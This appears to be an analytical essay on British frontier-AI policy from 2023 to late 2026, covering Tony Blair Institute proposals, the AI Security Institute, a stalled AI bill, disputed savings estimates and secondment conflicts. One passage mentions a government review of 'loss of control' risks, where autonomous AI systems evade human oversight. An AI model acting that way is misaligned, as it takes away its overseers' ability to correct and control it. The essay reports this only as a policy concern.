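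The obvious remedy is a legal right of access, but most developers are abroad and could respond by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all. Macon-Cooney and colleagues seem to have foreseen this, because they made compulsion depend on international agreement. Their proposal that governments refuse to buy untested models is probably the most practical option for a country of Britain's size, since it requires power only over the state's own purchases, not over foreign companies.

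### The institute's advice on an AI bill

After Labour won the July 2024 election, ministers reportedly planned a short bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute published a position paper on the plan on 12 September 2024. Its six authors were Jakob Mökander and Marie Teo of the institute, Helen Margetts, Robert Trager and Keegan McBride of Oxford University, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student who had advised the technology secretary. They thanked Westgarth for research.

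Mökander and his co-authors wanted the law to guarantee AISI's independence and require well-funded developers to manage and report risks, including after release. They wanted expert bodies, rather than the act itself, to set compute thresholds, testing methods and the terms of access to models, so that these could change with the technology. They suggested combining several measures, such as computation and training cost, because each is unreliable alone. Smaller developers would be exempt at first.

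They insisted that AISI should not become a regulator. It would publish evidence on whether companies complied, and existing regulators would enforce the rules. Ministers might have the power to impose penalties pending a decision on whether a new regulator was necessary. This separated research from enforcement more sharply than the 2023 report did. The plan would also have required much stronger regulators, and the government had given existing ones just £10 million to build their AI capabilities.

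The paper warned ministers not to rush the bill, but suggested early 2025 as a good time to introduce it. More than two years later, the government still has not introduced one.

### British law in late 2026

Ministers have instead been adding AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October, the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that the government would look at using the bill to deal with "loss of control", where autonomous systems evade human oversight, and at how organisations could report near misses.

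The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said its purpose was to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave what appears to be the same clause a much broader reading. She argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect it, demand tests and impose sanctions wherever it was based. Smith opposes the clause, but the two accounts are compatible, because governments often take wide powers for narrow purposes.

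Even on Smith's reading, the clause differs greatly from the 2023 proposals. It applies to developers through the customers who use their models, regardless of how capable the models are or how much computation went into them. A company's most powerful unreleased model would probably fall outside it, because no hospital or power station uses that model yet.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it listed ten gaps. The state has no statutory right to see models before release and no power to halt a dangerous one, and companies have no general duty to report AI incidents. The list also covers liability and whistleblower protection, which the 2023 report barely discussed.

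Other governments have gone further. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations to evaluate them, manage their risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

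Breese reported in October 2026 that the British government has been divided over how far to go (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The government will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common standards before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict the country's access to technology developed overseas.

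Britain would lose a good deal if it were cut off from frontier AI. In two pilots, the government's cyber teams used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. But the evidence that regulation would cut the country off is thin. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 per cent. The EU's extra four percentage points may partly reflect its AI Act, but European privacy and competition rules could also account for them.

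## Reforming the state, and the dispute over the Tony Blair Institute's influence

In the forum post that launched the June 2023 report, the writer, probably Westgarth, warned that more money and better policies would achieve little if the wrong people and bodies carried them out. The writer alluded to "people, ideas, machines, in that order", a slogan popular with critics of the civil service. Westgarth also used the slogan in his 2026 essay and said people repeat it so often because it is true.

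Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. In the 2023 report, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the government's advisory bodies had failed to notice the transformer or its use in language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Even the latest AI strategies of the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) barely mentioned such models. Neural networks had long been out of fashion in Britain, so senior academics often knew little about them, and most people who understood them worked for technology companies.

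Missing one breakthrough doesn't prove that a committee gives bad advice, since most people outside a few laboratories missed it too. The group's solution also had an obvious drawback, because it would give "leading global tech companies" more say in advising the government that was supposed to regulate them.

### What became of the proposals

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to dissolve the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019. The council closed in 2023, and that September the Foundation Model Taskforce announced its own advisory board, whose members included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. This was close to what the forum post had asked for, though it is unclear how much the report influenced these changes.

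They also wanted to wind down the Turing Institute's AI work and spend the money on Sentinel. They did not accept that the institute had simply lacked funds, because groups such as EleutherAI had made progress on fairly small budgets. An investor who spoke at the report's launch agreed in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that the institute had failed to deliver. Ministers kept the institute and built AISI separately. But in July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told it to focus on defence and national security, and its chief executive announced her departure soon afterwards.

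The outside expert panel does not appear to have been set up. It would have regularly answered questions about AI progress and published the results, as a University of Chicago panel does for economics. The closest equivalent is probably the International AI Safety Report. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, say AISI brought together more than 100 experts to write it. But a jointly written report tends to obscure disagreements that a poll would reveal.

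The proposal for "tours of duty" later caused the most trouble. Technical experts and executives would spend a year in government, while officials would spend time in AI laboratories. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recognised the risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They suggested a code of conduct but insisted that it not be onerous. Britain now has several such schemes, including a fellowship backed by Meta that places AI specialists in government. Westgarth called his own secondment a "tour of duty" in his newsletter, though he was a policy adviser, not an engineer or executive.

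### An AI-assisted state and its £40 billion

The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) is about how the state itself could use AI. Alexander Iosad and Westgarth of TBI and David Railton of Faculty wrote it, according to the institute's press release, *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024).

They imagined a British government in 2030 with three new systems. A digital public assistant would find the services a citizen qualified for, fill in most of the forms and let the citizen correct mistakes. Civil servants would work with AI helpers that handled casework, records and procurement and would get more autonomy as they proved reliable. Ministers would have a "National Policy Twin", a shared model of government data on which they could test hundreds of versions of a policy. An "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 would run the programme, and its head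 would report to the prime minister.

The estimate of what this would be worth rests on one multiplication:

one third of tasks × £176.2 billion in staff costs ≈ £58 billion a year

The third came from internal government analysis cited by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The staff costs cover the whole public sector except local government. Iosad, Railton and Westgarth assumed that the gains would build up between 2025 and 2029 and adjusted them for inflation, which gave about £200 billion over five years, or £40 billion a year. They put the total costs at £9.2 billion, about half of it for computing power. They said the £40 billion was what would remain after costs, but it seems to be the figure before costs. Subtracting the costs leaves about £38 billion a year.

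The paper's inconsistent use of "a third" matters much more than that slip. It variously says that AI could improve "up to a third" of public-sector tasks, replace "at least a third" of routine tasks, and automate about a third of all tasks. Only the last claim comes close to justifying the sum. If half of all work were routine, replacing a third of that routine work would be worth £29 billion, not £58 billion.

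Saving time also doesn't necessarily save money. One of the paper's examples is a teacher who no longer has to do 12 hours of unpaid overtime a week. That would greatly improve the teacher's life, but it wouldn't reduce the school's wage bill. In their foreword, Blair and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, wrote that government could save up to £40 billion a year. But the calculation shows a productivity gain, which becomes a saving only if the state employs fewer people or avoids hiring more.

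Air Street Press had also warned in 2023 that AI needs well-defined tasks and large, clean datasets. It cited DeepMind, which had dropped its original AI plans for one NHS project and built a task-management app instead. Iosad and his co-authors did budget up to £2.5 billion for linking government data. Their budget excluded replacing old computer systems, which they thought might cost £10 billion but would pay for itself.

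### Which paper the critics attacked

The best-known criticism concerns a different paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, published in July 2024. As Dunton (2024) reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, the paper estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector workers' time. This would be worth £10 billion a year by the end of the parliament, but would eliminate 1.15 million jobs over two parliaments. The paper made clear that the savings depended on ministers choosing to cut the workforce, which the May paper was less open about.

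The July paper used GPT-4 to judge which tasks AI could do. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) reported reactions from experts, one of whom compared the method to shaking a Magic 8 Ball. The computer scientist Dallas Card at first suspected that the critics were being unfair. After reading the methodology, he concluded in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that the institute had basically just asked GPT-4, though he credited it with saying so openly.

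TBI replied that this oversimplified its research. According to PC Gamer's updated story, *The Tony Blair Institute ‘did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results’* (2024), TBI had trained its own version of ChatGPT. Training its own version answers the charge of carelessness, but a customised model can still be wrong about what a nurse or a caseworker does at work.

Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, attach this criticism to the wrong paper. They say that people ridiculed the £40 billion estimate for relying on ChatGPT, and they cite the May paper that Westgarth co-wrote, but that estimate used the government's figure of a third. Shearer and Davies also object to counting automated work as a like-for-like saving, and that objection also applies to the May paper.

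The blog post *Lies, damn lies, and business cases for AI hype* attacks the May paper's claim that businesses using AI tools are 40 per cent more efficient. That claim came from a Google Cloud-sponsored survey of executives. The criticism is fair, but the £40 billion figure does not depend on the survey.

In a later study, the Turing Institute and its government partners used better evidence about how public employees spend their time, taken from an official time-use survey. They estimated that generative AI could support about 41 per cent of working time (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*). But supporting a task may save very little of the time it takes. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a single productivity estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require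 more robust evidence'*).

### Nine gatekeepers

Westgarth left government more worried about its procedures than its ideas. His newsletter essay "Is Britain the Lawyerly Society?" opens with the end of his secondment, which he says affected him profoundly. He set out his argument in the 2026 essay "Accurate Maps, Wrong Country".

In Westgarth's experience, a proposal to spend more than about £5 million may need approval from nine people or bodies, including directors, special advisers, lawyers, the Treasury and Number 10. If each independently approved 90 per cent of proposals, only 39 per cent would be approved by all nine. Westgarth accepts that the state has limited money and that somebody has to choose how to spend it, but he objects to a system in which any of the nine can stop a project and nobody is accountable for the result.

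His main example is OpenBind, the protein-data consortium he helped fund. Its members included the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the Nobel laureate David Baker, and only Britain's national synchrotron could produce the data. Officials still spent months asking why there had been no open competition and whether the grant broke subsidy rules. Written endorsements from Baker and Isomorphic eventually helped get the grant approved. Westgarth admits that some of the scrutiny improved how the project was run.

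Westgarth advises officials to use public events as deadlines, get second opinions on legal advice, bring in capable people from outside, and occasionally go around the normal process by approaching a minister's political advisers. He took more risks of this kind because he was in government only briefly, and he says he probably overstepped at times. A reader replied that he was assuming civil servants should pursue their own policy ideas, when ministers mostly expect them to carry out ministers' ideas. The objection is serious because some of the obstacles that frustrated Westgarth also stop unelected officials from spending public money on projects they like.

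By its own assessment, the government has also made more progress on the AI Opportunities Action Plan than Westgarth's account would suggest. After a year, ministers counted 38 of the plan's 50 commitments as met, but only half of the commitments on regulation, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026). Westgarth recalls that one agency's answer to each of the 50 recommendations was, in effect, to keep funding what it already did, and commitments met in that way would change very little.

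### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, Westgarth's old department, when he became prime minister in July 2026, less than three and a half years after Sunak created it. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, AI strategy and AISI moved closer to the prime minister, research went to an enlarged business department, and digital services and online safety went to the culture department. Narayan became the first minister of state for AI. He attends Cabinet but has no department or budget of his own.

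The change partly fulfils what Westgarth and his co-authors had asked for. A new AI Taskforce sits at the centre of government, and its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. But Narayan leads the taskforce, which also answers to the cabinet secretary, so it is unclear who would have the final say in a disagreement. The May 2024 paper called for one person to be in charge and for AI strategy and the government's digital teams to be brought together, but the reorganisation separates them. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that abolishing DSIT risked losing focus, expertise and coordination.

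Much of the expertise has survived so far because the people have stayed. Ollie Ilott, a founding director of AISI who later ran AI policy at DSIT, now leads the taskforce's officials, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the taskforce on security. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, AISI was trusted enough to be the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. AISI seems to have given the state more lasting capacity than DSIT did, but that capacity depends on a fairly small number of people who could earn much more elsewhere.

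### Whose advice, and who pays for it?

Critics of TBI have a strong case even without the ChatGPT episode. Larry Ellison, one of its main funders, co-founded Oracle, which sells databases, cloud computing and health-record systems to governments. *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* reports that he has given more than $100 million. That is more than the institute's turnover in 2021, which UnHerd (2024) put at $81 million. TBI advises governments to buy more cloud computing and link up their data, and Oracle could profit from both. The May 2024 paper lists Oracle first among the cloud companies from which the state should seek good rates.

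The institute also has unusual access to government. Clarke (2024) described a tight group of Blairite ministers carrying out Blair's vision for AI in government. The Treasury later invited TBI, Faculty, IBM and others to advise on using AI in public services. In *Treasury calls in Blair thinktank to advise on using AI*, Donald Campbell of the campaign group Foxglove called the potential conflict of interest "blindingly obvious". The Treasury said the meeting showed its commitment to working with the private sector.

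In *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, published by the news site openDemocracy, Shone (2026) reported on people who had moved between TBI and DSIT. The civil servant in the headline is Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's AI incubator. She left government and then returned to DSIT on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, which Ellison founded. She said she returned to hand over her team. She now works for TBI.

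openDemocracy (2026) also names Westgarth, reporting that TBI paid for him to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. The report opens by describing a TBI employee who claimed a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan. But the words it later quotes from Westgarth's LinkedIn page are about "delivering" the plan, which is also how he describes the job in his essay. Helping to deliver a plan still gives an adviser influence, but much less than writing it.

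Faculty, TBI's partner on the May 2024 paper, also seconded an employee to DSIT for four months. The paper had recommended secondments between government and AI companies, and said that most of the specialised tools departments needed would benefit from outside expertise and collaboration with private AI firms. Since Labour took office, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Nothing shows that the secondment helped it win them, but officials who depend on advice from companies with a stake in the outcome may struggle to notice when it is bad. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, told openDemocracy that such arrangements would lock Britain into paying rent to large technology companies.

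Shearer and Davies argue more broadly that public money and computing power will mostly strengthen already dominant companies unless the state demands something in return, such as ownership stakes or open models. This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, and it is a better criticism of Westgarth's work than the claim that he serves Big Tech. The 2023 report recommended that companies report their training runs and submit to tests, and it warned that AI companies could become more powerful than the state. But it contained much less about what the public should get in return for its support.

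The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that secondees follow the usual rules on propriety. TBI said that Westgarth's secondment was public knowledge because he had announced it at the time. He did write publicly about the work in January 2025, so the charge of secrecy is weak, though being open about the secondment does not remove any conflict of interest.

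The civil service does have too few technical staff. The May 2024 paper reported that 37 per cent of its digital and data recruitment campaigns failed, and that people with AI skills could earn three to ten times as much in the technology industry. The shortage is a good reason to borrow engineers but a weaker reason to borrow policy advisers, whom the civil service already employs in large numbers, and it doesn't explain why a think tank should pay them. Iosad, Railton and Westgarth estimated that the government could pay its AI specialists three-quarters of the market rate for about £110 million a year, which would be a small price for expertise that no outside organisation funds.
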